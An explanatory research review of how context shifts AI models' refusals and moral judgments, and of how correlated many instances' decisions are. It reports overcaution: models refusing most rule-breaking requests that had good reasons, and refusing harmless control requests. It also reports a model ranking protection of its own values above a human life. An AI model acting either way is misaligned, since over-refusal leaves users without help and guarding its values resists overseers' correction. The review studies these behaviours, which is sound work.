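Anthropic ranks the parties whose instructions Claude should follow. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as Anthropic first, then operators (businesses that build products on Claude), then users. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out this ranking and states that Anthropic uses the document in training and that it directly shapes Claude's behaviour.

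Training affects every instance of a model, an operator's system prompt can affect every instance of a product, and a user's message affects only one conversation. A shared system prompt can therefore make one operator's instances differ from another's, but not from one another.

More than a fifth of moral verdicts changed when van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt.

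### Requests for help in gaining power

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how context affects refusals when a user asks for help changing who holds power. It defines power as a person's capacity to get the outcomes they want. It tested 24 models, half from US and half from Chinese developers, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

The requests shift power in three ways. In self-empowerment, the user gains power and nobody loses any. In disempowerment, the user wants someone else to lose power but gains none. In a power grab, the user takes power from someone else, for example by getting a promotion that displaces the person above them. Each type has 192 requests, set in contexts such as work, government and markets. No request specifies a method, so a refusal can't be an objection to the method.

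Another 192 control requests would not shift power but might still lead a cautious model to refuse. Some are for dark fiction or an account of how a type of scam works. Each model received all 768 requests once each, with reasoning switched off and a system prompt stating only that it was a helpful assistant.

An automated judge counted an answer as a refusal if it gave no significant help towards the user's goal. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% of 60 test answers, with a kappa of 0.77.

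On average, the models refused 3.1% of self-empowerment requests, 14.5% of disempowerment requests and 23.6% of power grabs. Refusal rates rose in this order for all 24 models. The models refused 20.3% of the control requests.

A power grab combines the user's gain with the target's loss. If models refused only because of the gain or the loss separately, they should refuse power grabs at most 17.6% of the time, which is the sum of the refusal rates for the other two types of scenario. The actual rate was 6 percentage points higher, and 20 of the 24 models refused power grabs more often than the sum of their own two rates. The combination therefore seems to prompt refusals that neither part would prompt alone, assuming the three sets of scenarios are otherwise comparable.

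Refusal of power grabs also rose with the number of people who would lose power, from 13.8% when the target was one person to 41.3% when it was a society. Refusal of the control requests did not rise in this way. Most people would consider the number of people affected relevant, so this is evidence that refusals depend on the stakes.

The user's existing power had less effect on refusals. Martorell and colleagues found no clear effect within any one type of request, but when they combined the three types, the odds of refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) rose by 36% with each step up in power, from newcomer to established to dominant.

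### What PowerBench shows about consistency

Models that refused one type of request more often also tended to refuse the other types more often. Spearman's rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.61 and 0.88 for every pair of request types, including the control. Grok 4.3 refused 35.1% of all power-shifting requests, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused 1.0%.

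A model's general level of caution therefore seems to be stable and shared by its instances. It doesn't fully explain refusal rates, since the lowest correlation was between power grabs and the control. ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Turbo, for example, refused 24.5% of power grabs and 9.9% of control requests, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 21.9% of power grabs and 31.2% of control requests.

These rankings don't show how often a model would reverse its decision on the same request, because Martorell and colleagues sent each request only once and ran most of the models at temperature zero.

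### The same request from a different user

Martorell and colleagues also changed who was asking. In one version, the user said it was an AI agent. This version left out requests about health, so the table gives a separate human baseline for it. In another, the system prompt gave the user's country and the request gave the target's nationality.

| Request | Original | Nationalities named | Original, without health | AI agent asking |
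|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | 3.1% | 7.7% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Disempowerment | 14.5% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 19.9% |
| Power grab | 23.6% | 31.6% | 21.8% | 29.7% |
| Control | 20.3% | 24.7% | 20.3% | 23.3% |

Models refused AI agents more often for every type of request. When changing the user to an AI agent altered a model's decision on a power-shifting request, the new decision was a refusal 71% to 76% of the time. This tendency was weaker on control requests, so the models seem to have been especially reluctant to help AI agents gain or shift power. For power grabs, the tendency was stronger when the target was one person than when it was a society, partly because models already refused so many requests to seize power over a society, whoever asked.

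This could be a bias or good judgment. Someone worried about AI systems accumulating power would want models to be more careful when an AI is asking. But that caution also gives an AI agent a reason to pose as a human, which would be easy because the original requests contain nothing about who is asking.

Naming nationalities raised refusals of power-grab requests by 8 percentage points, about as much as having an AI agent ask. Which country was on which side mattered much less. When Martorell and colleagues swapped the countries of the user and the target between the US side and the Chinese side, the average refusal rate changed by at most 1.7 points for any type of request.

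Many individual decisions changed despite that small average. The swap used two pairings, the US with China and a US ally with a Chinese ally, which gives 384 comparisons of power grabs for each model. On average, the decision changed in 57 of these comparisons, or about 15%. Most of the changes cancelled out because models refused some requests only before the swap and others only after it.

To measure whether the changes favoured one side, Martorell and colleagues calculated

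$$D = \frac{b-c}{b+c}$$

where $b$ is the number of requests refused only in the new version and $c$ is the number refused only in the old one. A value of 1 means that every change was towards refusal, −1 means that every change was away from it, and 0 means an even split.

Chance alone can make $D$ large when few decisions change. If four decisions change and each is equally likely to go either way, the average absolute value of $D$ is 0.375. The researchers therefore subtracted the absolute value expected by chance. On power-shifting requests, the remaining bias between the US and Chinese sides was 0.14.

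They tested this correction by swapping two countries that lean towards neither power, such as Chile and Jordan. The pair varied between requests and its order was arbitrary, so even a model that favours some countries should show no overall effect in either direction. The result was −0.004, very close to zero.

This neutral swap shows how one-sided the changes would look by chance, but not how often decisions would change by chance. Some of the 15% of decisions that changed above may therefore have changed by chance rather than because of nationality.

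Unexpectedly, models were more willing to help others take power from the US than to help US users take power from others, with 16% lower odds of refusal. For self-empowerment, where nobody loses power, models instead favoured US users. American and Chinese models showed the same pattern, so they weren't simply favouring their developers' countries.

Models also refused users from China more often than users from the US for every type of request, including the control. For power grabs, the odds of refusal were 36% higher. This difference has little apparent moral justification, since the scenario and the help requested were the same.

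### Language and claims about the user

Martorell and colleagues also translated the requests into seven languages. Averaged over models, refusal rates across the eight languages, including the original, differed by at most 5 percentage points for any type of request. Individual models showed larger differences. The gap in the odds of refusal between the languages a model refused most and least often was 1.5 to 2 times as large as chance would produce.

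Each model tended to refuse more often in the same languages across the three types of power-shifting request, but different models had almost unrelated rankings of languages by refusal rate. Two instances of one model that talk to users in different languages may therefore have systematically different refusal rates. Some of the difference may come from the model's poor skills in some languages, since an answer that fails to engage with the request counts as a refusal.

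In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in the country they concerned. Models developed in China refused substantially more often when that country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. They were especially likely to refuse requests that could help people organise, even for a peaceful gathering in support of the government.

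These refusals follow a distinction that matters to a government worried about collective action, but few people would call it a moral distinction. The models also deflected requests more often in Chinese, instead of openly declining them, so a test that counted only explicit refusals would miss some of the effect.

Models can refuse more often when a request states a professional purpose, even though such a purpose should usually count in favour of helping. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested four small models with requests that claimed to come from a lawyer or a supreme court. Three of them refused these requests significantly more often than the same requests without the claim. Two of the three, Gemma and Apertus, refused more often with the claim than with an explicit attempt to override their safety training. The fourth model, Qwen 3, almost never refused.

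*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) examined requests for jokes about social groups, where it is harder to decide whether the user's identity is morally relevant. Models refused about 15 percentage points less often when the speaker was blind or a janitor than when the request named only the group being joked about. Claude refused 20 points more often when a straight person wanted a joke about bisexual people.

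Whether a joke is cruel can depend on who tells it, so some difference may be reasonable. The paper objects to both effects, because the first implies that some groups are weak and the second implies that others have bad intentions.

### Good reasons to break a rule

A model that judges requests on their merits should be more willing to help someone break a rule when there is a good reason to break it. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 1,290 invented cases in which someone wants help getting around a rule. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, employers, landlords and housing associations.

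In the control cases, the rule was just and fairly applied. In the others, the authority had no right to impose the rule, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. One user, for example, was a journalist under authoritarian censorship. Another model screened out cases in which a reasonable person might defend the rule.

Pattison and colleagues collected answers from 18 configurations of recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They counted an answer as help only if it contained practical advice the user could follow, not just sympathy or a suggestion to use official channels. This standard is stricter than PowerBench's. The models helped in 4.2% of the control cases and 24.6% of the others. They helped most often, in 32.9% of cases, when the authority was illegitimate.

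Good reasons made help about six times as likely, but even then the models refused 75.4% of the time. Some of these refusals had another explanation, since 57.4% of the cases with a good reason called for information that could itself be dangerous. When the researchers left such cases out, the models responded much more clearly to the reasons, helping about 40% of the time when there was a good one and about 7% when there wasn't.

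Many models discussed the reason and then refused anyway. According to the automated judge, 56.5% of the refusals considered whether the rule deserved to be followed. This figure is probably too high, because the judge found such discussion more often than human reviewers did. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models can often recognise that a rule is questionable and still refuse.

A model can reasonably refuse even when it accepts the argument, because it has only the user's account, and someone who wants to break a just rule could make up a story about an unjust landlord. A policy of pointing people to official channels might prevent some harm, but it would fail users whose accounts were true and who had no fair way to appeal. In the screened cases, the story makes the injustice clear, but the model can't check whether the story is true.

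Helping more often doesn't always reflect better judgment. Grok 4 helped in 58.0% of cases with a good reason, the highest rate of any configuration, but also in 33.5% of control cases. The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped in only 7.7% to 10.8% of cases with a good reason, and extended reasoning made almost no difference for the full-sized model.

### Values with and without a system prompt

Context can also affect whether a model will state an opinion. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, was asked 55 World Values Survey questions five times each at a temperature of 1.0, with a system prompt asking for the option that best represented its view. It gave at least two usable answers to 47 of the questions, and on 40 of those, its usable answers all agreed.

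Without the system prompt, it refused 44.4% of the time instead of 14.9%, often on the grounds that it had no personal beliefs. But its answers hardly changed on the 33 questions it answered both with and without the prompt. Twenty-five stayed the same, and the average shift across all 33 was 0.21 points, on scales that mostly had 2 to 11 options. The largest change was in its rating of how justifiable prostitution is, which moved from 5 to 7 on a ten-point scale.

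The system prompt seems to have had a much larger effect on whether Claude answered than on the answers it gave. The answers can't be compared for the 22 questions it always refused without the prompt, and those may be the ones where its answers depend most on context.

In another test, Claude gave advice on dilemmas related to the same 55 questions, with the user writing from one of 12 countries or giving no country. Another model rated the values implied by each answer. When the user named a country, the rating changed in 138 of 545 comparisons (25%). The advice moved towards the values common in that country in 83 of these and away from them in 55, a net shift of only about 5% of all comparisons. Claude answered each version only once, so some of the changes must be due to chance.

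Such stability is reassuring to anyone who thinks the answers are right or wants every user to be treated the same. But good advice can depend on the user's country, for example where the law punishes something that is legal elsewhere. Only 3.5% of Claude's responses stated that the answer depended on the user's culture or personal values. The ratings covered only the values behind the advice, so Claude may have adjusted its practical suggestions without affecting the ratings.

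Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave survey answers very similar to Sonnet 4's (correlation 0.956). This suggests that the values come from training the two models share rather than from the prompt.

Trhlik and colleagues found that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more sensitive to context. They had it choose between outcomes while preparing different kinds of text. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing a single death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script, and in none when writing a news article or a Reddit post or when no task was stated.

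The two results differ partly because they come from different kinds of measurement. A survey measures broad positions, such as support for women's rights, which can stay the same while answers to close comparisons change.

The effect of the task is larger than chance would produce. In a related test on Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the model's preferences between countries in 37% of comparisons. Changing the temperature did so in 5%, about the rate of false positives expected by chance.

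### Assigned personas

An operator can also tell a model to play a character. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave 15 models 100 personas and a standard questionnaire about morality. Each model answered each of the 30 questions ten times per persona, on a scale from 0 to 5.

This design separates variation within a persona from variation between personas. Let $\sigma_{pq}$ be the standard deviation of persona $p$'s repeated answers to question $q$, and let $\tau_q$ be the standard deviation of the personas' average answers to that question. With $P$ personas and $Q$ questions, the two measures are

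$$\bar\sigma = \frac{1}{PQ}\sum_{p,q}\sigma_{pq}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_q \tau_q$$

Costa and colleagues report two measures, which they call robustness ($1/\bar\sigma$) and susceptibility ($S$). The table converts robustness back into points on the scale so the two can be compared.

| Model | Spread within a persona | Spread between personas | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.009 | 0.75 | 81 |
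| GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 1.04 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.23 | 0.71 | 3.1 |
| Grok 4 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 2.3 |

In every model, the choice of persona mattered more than chance. Claude was by far the most consistent within a persona, with almost identical answers from one instance to the next, but it changed about as much between personas as the other models did. Two instances of Claude with different personas could therefore consistently disagree.

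The models ran at a temperature of 0.1, so the ratios would be smaller at ordinary settings. When Costa and colleagues examined OpenAI's models at higher temperatures, the spread within a persona grew quickly, while the spread between personas changed much less.

Costa and colleagues found that models from the same developer had similar scores for stability within a persona, whatever their size. They suggest that this stability comes mainly from the later training that turns a model into an assistant. This is plausible, but six developers are too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause.

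Some of the shifts were large. Averaged over all the models, the score for respect for authority was 2.55 without a persona, 4.58 with one persona and 1.64 with another. These answers don't show that the models' own values had changed, because the models had been told to answer as someone else. Operators could assign different personas to make instances respond less alike, but the differences would come from the operators' choice of roles.

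### The user's profession

A model can also change its moral judgments when nobody has given it a role. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) had users with 20 different professions discuss their work with GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The users expressed no moral views, then asked the model to rate how wrong one of ten acts was, such as killing, deceiving or breaking the law, from 0 to 100.

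Each combination of profession and act had 30 separate conversations at a temperature of 1.0, so the researchers could compare the effect of profession with chance. They calculated

$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{between}}}{SS_{\text{between}}+SS_{\text{within}}}$$

where $SS_{\text{between}}$ is the variation between professions and $SS_{\text{within}}$ is the variation among repeated ratings for the same profession, both as sums of squares. Chance alone would give a value of about 0.03 with this many professions and samples. The actual values ranged from 0.11 for Gemini's ratings of killing to 0.73 for GPT-4.1 mini's ratings of deception.

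A high share can reflect a small difference when the ratings vary little in total. Gemini's ratings of killing averaged 99.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.45, so the effect of profession was detectable but trivial. For breaking the law, average ratings differed between professions by up to 21.7 points in Gemini and up to 36.2 points in GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini rated breaking the law as worse than killing when the user was a judge or a debt collector.

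The user's job doesn't change how wrong an act is, so these shifts look like errors. For the vaguest acts, though, a model may be using the conversation to infer what is meant. "Breaking the law" could mean joining a banned protest or threatening someone over a debt, which would explain why ratings were lower for community organisers than for debt collectors. This explanation is less convincing for acts whose meaning is clearer.

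Both models are small and neither used reasoning, so the effect may differ in size in frontier models. Fourie and colleagues also had no neutral version for comparison, because in early trials the models attributed a profession to the user even when none was given.

### Which changes move decisions most

On average, morally relevant facts affected refusals most. In PowerBench, the refusal rate for power grabs rose by 27.5 percentage points when the target was a society instead of one person, more than three times the effect of having an AI agent ask. A good reason for breaking a rule had a similarly large effect, excluding requests for dangerous information. The user's country and language changed the average refusal rate much less.

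Averages can understate the effect of irrelevant details. Nationality labels can make a model refuse one request and accept another, so that users with equally good requests are treated differently even though the overall refusal rate stays the same. PowerBench used different scenarios for different targets instead of editing the same one, so it can't show whether the number of people affected changes individual decisions more reliably than nationality labels do.

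The choice of model mattered more than any of these changes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused 2.6% of power-grab requests and Grok 4.3 refused 53.1%, so an operator who wanted fewer refusals could reduce them more by switching models than by changing the information the model gets about the user.

An assigned persona had the clearest effect on moral opinions, and that effect reflects the operator's instructions rather than the facts of a case. A user's profession could also change ratings a lot, mainly for acts whose wrongness depends on the circumstances. Gemini's judgments of killing changed much less, although GPT-4.1 mini's were not as steady. Context can therefore cause the most disagreement between instances when the right answer is already open to dispute.

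## Whether many instances make many independent decisions

Suppose a company runs ten instances of a model with the same system prompt and gives each of them the same request, which the model refuses with probability $p$. Each instance samples its answer separately, so one instance's refusal doesn't help someone who already knows $p$ predict another's answer. The answers are independent, like tosses of a biased coin, and the chance that all ten instances comply is $(1-p)^{10}$.

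*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a paper on making AI systems more reliable by running many copies and taking a vote, assumes that runs with different random seeds make independent errors. This holds for repeated answers to one prompt but fails over a range of prompts, because all instances share the same refusal probability $p$ for each request, and $p$ is high for some requests and low for others. To someone who doesn't know $p$, one instance's refusal is good evidence that the others will refuse too.

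Instances given the same prompt decide independently only if they write their answers separately. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that answers vary much less when they follow from the same passage of reasoning, so copies that split off after the reasoning is written would nearly all make the same decision. Instances that read each other's answers can also influence each other.

### Correlation and the effective number of decisions

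As before, $p_x$ is the probability that the model refuses request $x$. Let $\bar p$ be its average over all requests. Two instances both refuse request $x$ with probability $p_x^2$, so over all requests they both refuse with probability $\operatorname{E}[p_x^2]$. If their decisions were unrelated, this would be $\bar p^2$. The difference between the two is $\operatorname{Var}(p_x)$, the covariance of the decisions. Dividing it by the variance of a single decision gives the correlation between instances:

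$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_x)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

This is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between requests. It is 0 if the model refuses every request with the same probability, and 1 if it always refuses some requests and never refuses the rest.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) splits disagreement between answers in the same way, into parts within and between prompts. For a yes-or-no decision, this gives another way to calculate the correlation:

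$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{chance that two answers to the same request differ}}{\text{chance that answers to two random requests differ}}$$

Correlation limits how much extra instances add. The share of $n$ instances that refuse has variance

$$\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

while the variance for $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent deciders would be $\bar p(1-\bar p)/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent decisions:

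$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Survey statisticians use the same formula when they sample people in groups, such as households, whose members tend to answer alike. As $n$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, so if the correlation is 0.5, a million instances count as no more than two independent ones.

Suppose a model always refuses 80% of the requests in a test, refuses another 10% half the time and never refuses the last 10%. Its average refusal rate is 0.85, and the variance of $p_x$ is 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.25 − 0.85² = 0.1025. The correlation between two instances' decisions on the same request is then 0.1025 / (0.85 × 0.15), or about 0.80, and ten instances count as about 1.2 independent decisions.

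All ten instances comply on about 10% of the requests, and nearly all of these are requests that the model never refuses. If each instance instead had an independent 85% chance of refusing any given request, all ten would comply with it only about 6 times in a billion.

The correlation alone doesn't determine how often all the instances comply. Suppose the refusal probabilities varied smoothly, following a beta distribution with the same average and correlation as in the example. All ten instances would then comply 8.7% of the time, close to the 10% above. But a thousand instances would all comply only about 3% of the time, compared with 10% in the example, because no request would have a refusal probability of exactly zero.

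### One round of asking or a hundred

Correlation between instances can make a harmful plan easier or harder to carry out, depending on how many helpers it needs and how often the planner can ask. Suppose a plan needs 20 helpers, and each complies with probability 0.05. If they decide independently and the planner asks each once, the chance that all 20 comply is 0.05²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶.

The chance of at least one success in $K$ independent tries is $1-(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is now the chance of success on each try. If the planner can make 100 attempts to fill each role, it fills a given role 99.4% of the time and all 20 roles about 89% of the time. *DIANOIA* (2026), a paper on reasoning with several AI agents, uses this formula as a baseline but notes that real agents are not independent.

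If all instances share one disposition, so that they all comply with the same 5% of plans and all refuse the other 95%, asking again about the same plan makes no difference.

| How the helpers decide | One try per role | 100 tries per role |
|---|---|---|
| Independent 5% chance on each try | About 1 in 10²⁶ | 89% |
| One disposition decides for all | 5% | 5% |

Copies of one model could produce either row. If every copy has the same 5% chance of complying each time someone makes the request, a persistent planner will still usually succeed. Only a much lower chance of compliance protects against repeated asking. At 0.01% per try, 100 tries would fill a given role only 1% of the time. Repeated asking is also risky for planners. At the 5% rate, they would receive nearly 380 refusals on average, and any instance able to report the request could expose them.

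Results in mathematics also depend on whether a task needs one success or a majority. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, attempt each of 50 olympiad-level problems eight times and took a weighted vote. The vote gave the right answer on 39.3 problems on average. According to an analysis by the competition's hosts, the model reaches the right answer at least once in 20 tries on about 45.5 problems. Some right answers therefore lose the vote, though a reliable way of checking answers could find them.

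Comparing the arguments behind the answers can find some right answers that a majority vote misses. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, had small models examine the points where several agents' reasoning diverged. When most agents were wrong but at least one was right, a majority vote would always fail, but this method found the right answer in 65% of cases on one set of mathematics problems and 82% on another.

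### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet gave a mathematical argument for trusting large juries. If jurors decide independently and each is right with probability $p$ above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. For an odd number of jurors $n$, it is

$$P_{\text{majority}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each juror is independently right with probability $p = 0.7$, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that when $p$ is below one half, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

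For copies of one model, $p$ must be the model's chance of answering that particular question correctly, which can differ greatly from its overall accuracy. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as more samples are drawn from one model, their vote settles on the answer the model gives more often, whether or not it is right.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on three quarters of questions and 10% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 70%, but a majority vote of nine copies is right on only 75% of questions, and adding more copies won't help. Nine jurors who each had an independent 70% chance of being right on every question would reach 90%.

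Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, derives a formula for three voters with average accuracy $p$ and correlation $\rho$, assuming that the chance of being right varies between questions according to a beta distribution. It simplifies to

$$M(\rho) = p + p(1-p)(2p-1)\,\frac{(1-\rho)^2}{1+\rho}$$

With $p = 0.7$, the majority is right 78.4% of the time when $\rho = 0$ and 71.4% when $\rho = 0.5$. At $\rho = 1$ it is right 70% of the time, no better than one voter.

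Disagreement between instances doesn't show that they have different views. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers end up on each side 61% of the time. Twenty samples from one model with a fixed 90% chance of giving a particular answer would split this way just as often.

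### Evidence from copies of one model

The studies that directly measured this correlation covered factual errors, forecasts and grading, not refusals. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judge whether an answer to a reasoning question matched the correct one. Each model judged every item ten times at a temperature of 0.7, with three different prompts. On the main set of 150 items, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

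Zhang and Martinez write that repeated samples are not independent. This is consistent with the coin-toss picture because they measured the correlation across items with the same true answer. In their statistical model, each item has its own probability of acceptance, and the ten judgments are independent once that probability is known.

The correlation between judgments did not consistently rise or fall with model size. With the benchmark's standard prompt, it was 0.89 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 0.50 for one with 1.7 billion and 0.72 for one with 32 billion. For the 32-billion-parameter model, going from ten judgments to twenty would raise the effective number of independent judgments only from 1.34 to 1.37.

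Some newer models are even more consistent when grading. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) had three GPT models and Gemini 3 Flash grade the same material repeatedly at a temperature of 1. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which for repeated yes-or-no answers is essentially the correlation $\rho$. The values ranged from 0.886 to 0.969, which makes seven gradings equivalent to between 1.03 and 1.11 independent ones. The majority grade from seven gradings was not significantly more accurate than a single grading.

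Not all recent models give highly correlated answers across runs. On one of the two survey questions in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, ten runs of GPT-5.4 mini were equivalent to about 1.6 independent runs, compared with 1.03 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten instances of Llama 3.1 8B bet in a prediction market on which of two answers to a question was true. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The instances' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using 40 instances barely changed that number and did not improve the market's accuracy.

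Each instance could see the current market price, so some of the correlation might have come from instances following one another. When Begin and colleagues ran instances separately with no market, the correlation was still 0.59 for Llama and averaged 0.68 across four small models.

They also tested the effect of preference training, which adjusts a model towards the kinds of answers raters prefer. In Tulu 3, a family of open models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. This fits the formula for $\rho$, since training that makes a model favour one answer more strongly pushes its probabilities towards 0 or 1. Safety training that makes refusals reliable should have the same effect, so high correlation can be a sign that the training worked.

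Temperature and assigned roles changed the correlation in Llama. The roles, such as sceptic and domain expert, gave the instances different ways to approach a question.

| Setting | Correlation | Ten instances count as | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 71.2% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.46 | 69.5% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 0.54 | 1.72 | 69.3% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.21 | 3.43 | 61.9% |
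| Market, same role for all | 0.60 | 1.57 | 70.4% |
| Market, ten different roles | 0.44 | 2.05 | 73.2% |

Different roles clearly lowered the correlation, but the accuracy figures for the two markets are too uncertain to show that the roles improved the forecasts. Stronger instructions had a larger effect. When some instances were told to bet against the truth, their errors had a correlation of −0.33 with those of the honest instances.

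A higher effective number is not always an improvement. Raising the temperature to 1.5 made the instances more independent by making them more random, and their accuracy fell. Ten coin flips would count as ten independent decisions, but the results would have no connection to the questions. Begin and colleagues found the lowest correlation between copies with the same instructions, 0.18, in a model that was right only 54.3% of the time.

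Giving copies different information can reduce correlation without this loss. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to distinguish members of the public from other speakers at city council meetings. The model did three versions of the task, with different examples and surrounding context. It was right 84.7% to 86.7% of the time on each version, and the majority answer was right 87.7% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 94.3% of the time. Under Zhang's formula, the result implies a correlation of roughly 0.4.

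To make the copies differ, Nitarach also told them to use different strategies on the olympiad problems. With each of three mixtures of strategies, the copies solved 38 to 40 problems, compared with the usual average of 39.3. Nitarach concludes that the copies' errors were already uncorrelated, because the estimated correlation was negative on every problem where it could be calculated.

Those estimates don't show whether the copies fail on the same problems, which would require a comparison between problems. Nitarach calculated the correlation separately for each problem, using the share of right answers on that problem as the baseline. Whenever some of $N$ attempts succeed and others fail, this calculation gives exactly $-1/(N-1)$, which is −0.14 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three.

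Some errors recur in every sample. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek made nine errors on trivia questions and Claude Sonnet made eight. Three further samples all repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Claude Sonnet's. A unanimous answer can therefore still be wrong, though these counts are very small.

For refusals, Larsen's stability figures give a rough lower limit on the correlation. If a request has a stability index of $s$, two answers to it differ on whether to refuse at most $2(1-s)$ of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, $s$ averaged 0.944, so answers to the same request differed at most 11.2% of the time. The model refused in 79.3% of its answers, so answers to two random requests would differ 32.8% of the time. The correlation was therefore at least 1 − 0.112/0.328, or 0.66, so ten instances count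 as at most 1.4 independent ones.

The same calculation gives at least 0.79 for Gemma 3 12B and at least 0.59 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For Qwen 3 8B it gives a lower limit of only 0.11, too low to be useful, because that model refused almost everything. All four models are small, and nearly all the requests were harmful, so these limits may not apply to frontier models or to ordinary use.

### Evidence from different models

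Begin and colleagues found that replacing copies of one model with different models reduced the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40, so shared weights don't explain all of it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

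Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered it to 1.94.

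On three tests of this kind, Kohli estimates that panels of people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The comparison is biased in favour of people because the annotators' majority defines the right answer, so most annotators can never be wrong about the same item, whereas most models can be.

Zhang's stock-market study also compares different models, but some of its results resemble those expected from copies of one model. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made daily calls on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. When all three recommended buying or selling the same stock, they all recommended buying in 97.0% of cases in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected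 64.9% if they had been independent.

This correlation doesn't show that the models reason alike, because any two advisers who always say "buy" will be right and wrong on the same days. Zhang also leaves out cases in which any of the three models advised holding the stock, which may remove some disagreements. The practical result still stands, because three advisers who always say "buy" are no more useful than one.

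Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs drawn from more than 350 models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice among the wrong options. Models from the same developer agreed somewhat more often. More accurate models also agreed more with each other, even when they came from different developers.

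Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. The gap probably overstates the effect of using similar models, because independent human recruiters would also have rejected some of the weaker applicants.

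Different models sometimes fail on different items. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) reports that a vote between models reading hazard codes for chemicals corrected 36 of 37 failures by a single model. Most of the failures concerned a few substances, so this is weak evidence that the models' errors were independent.

### The choice of baseline

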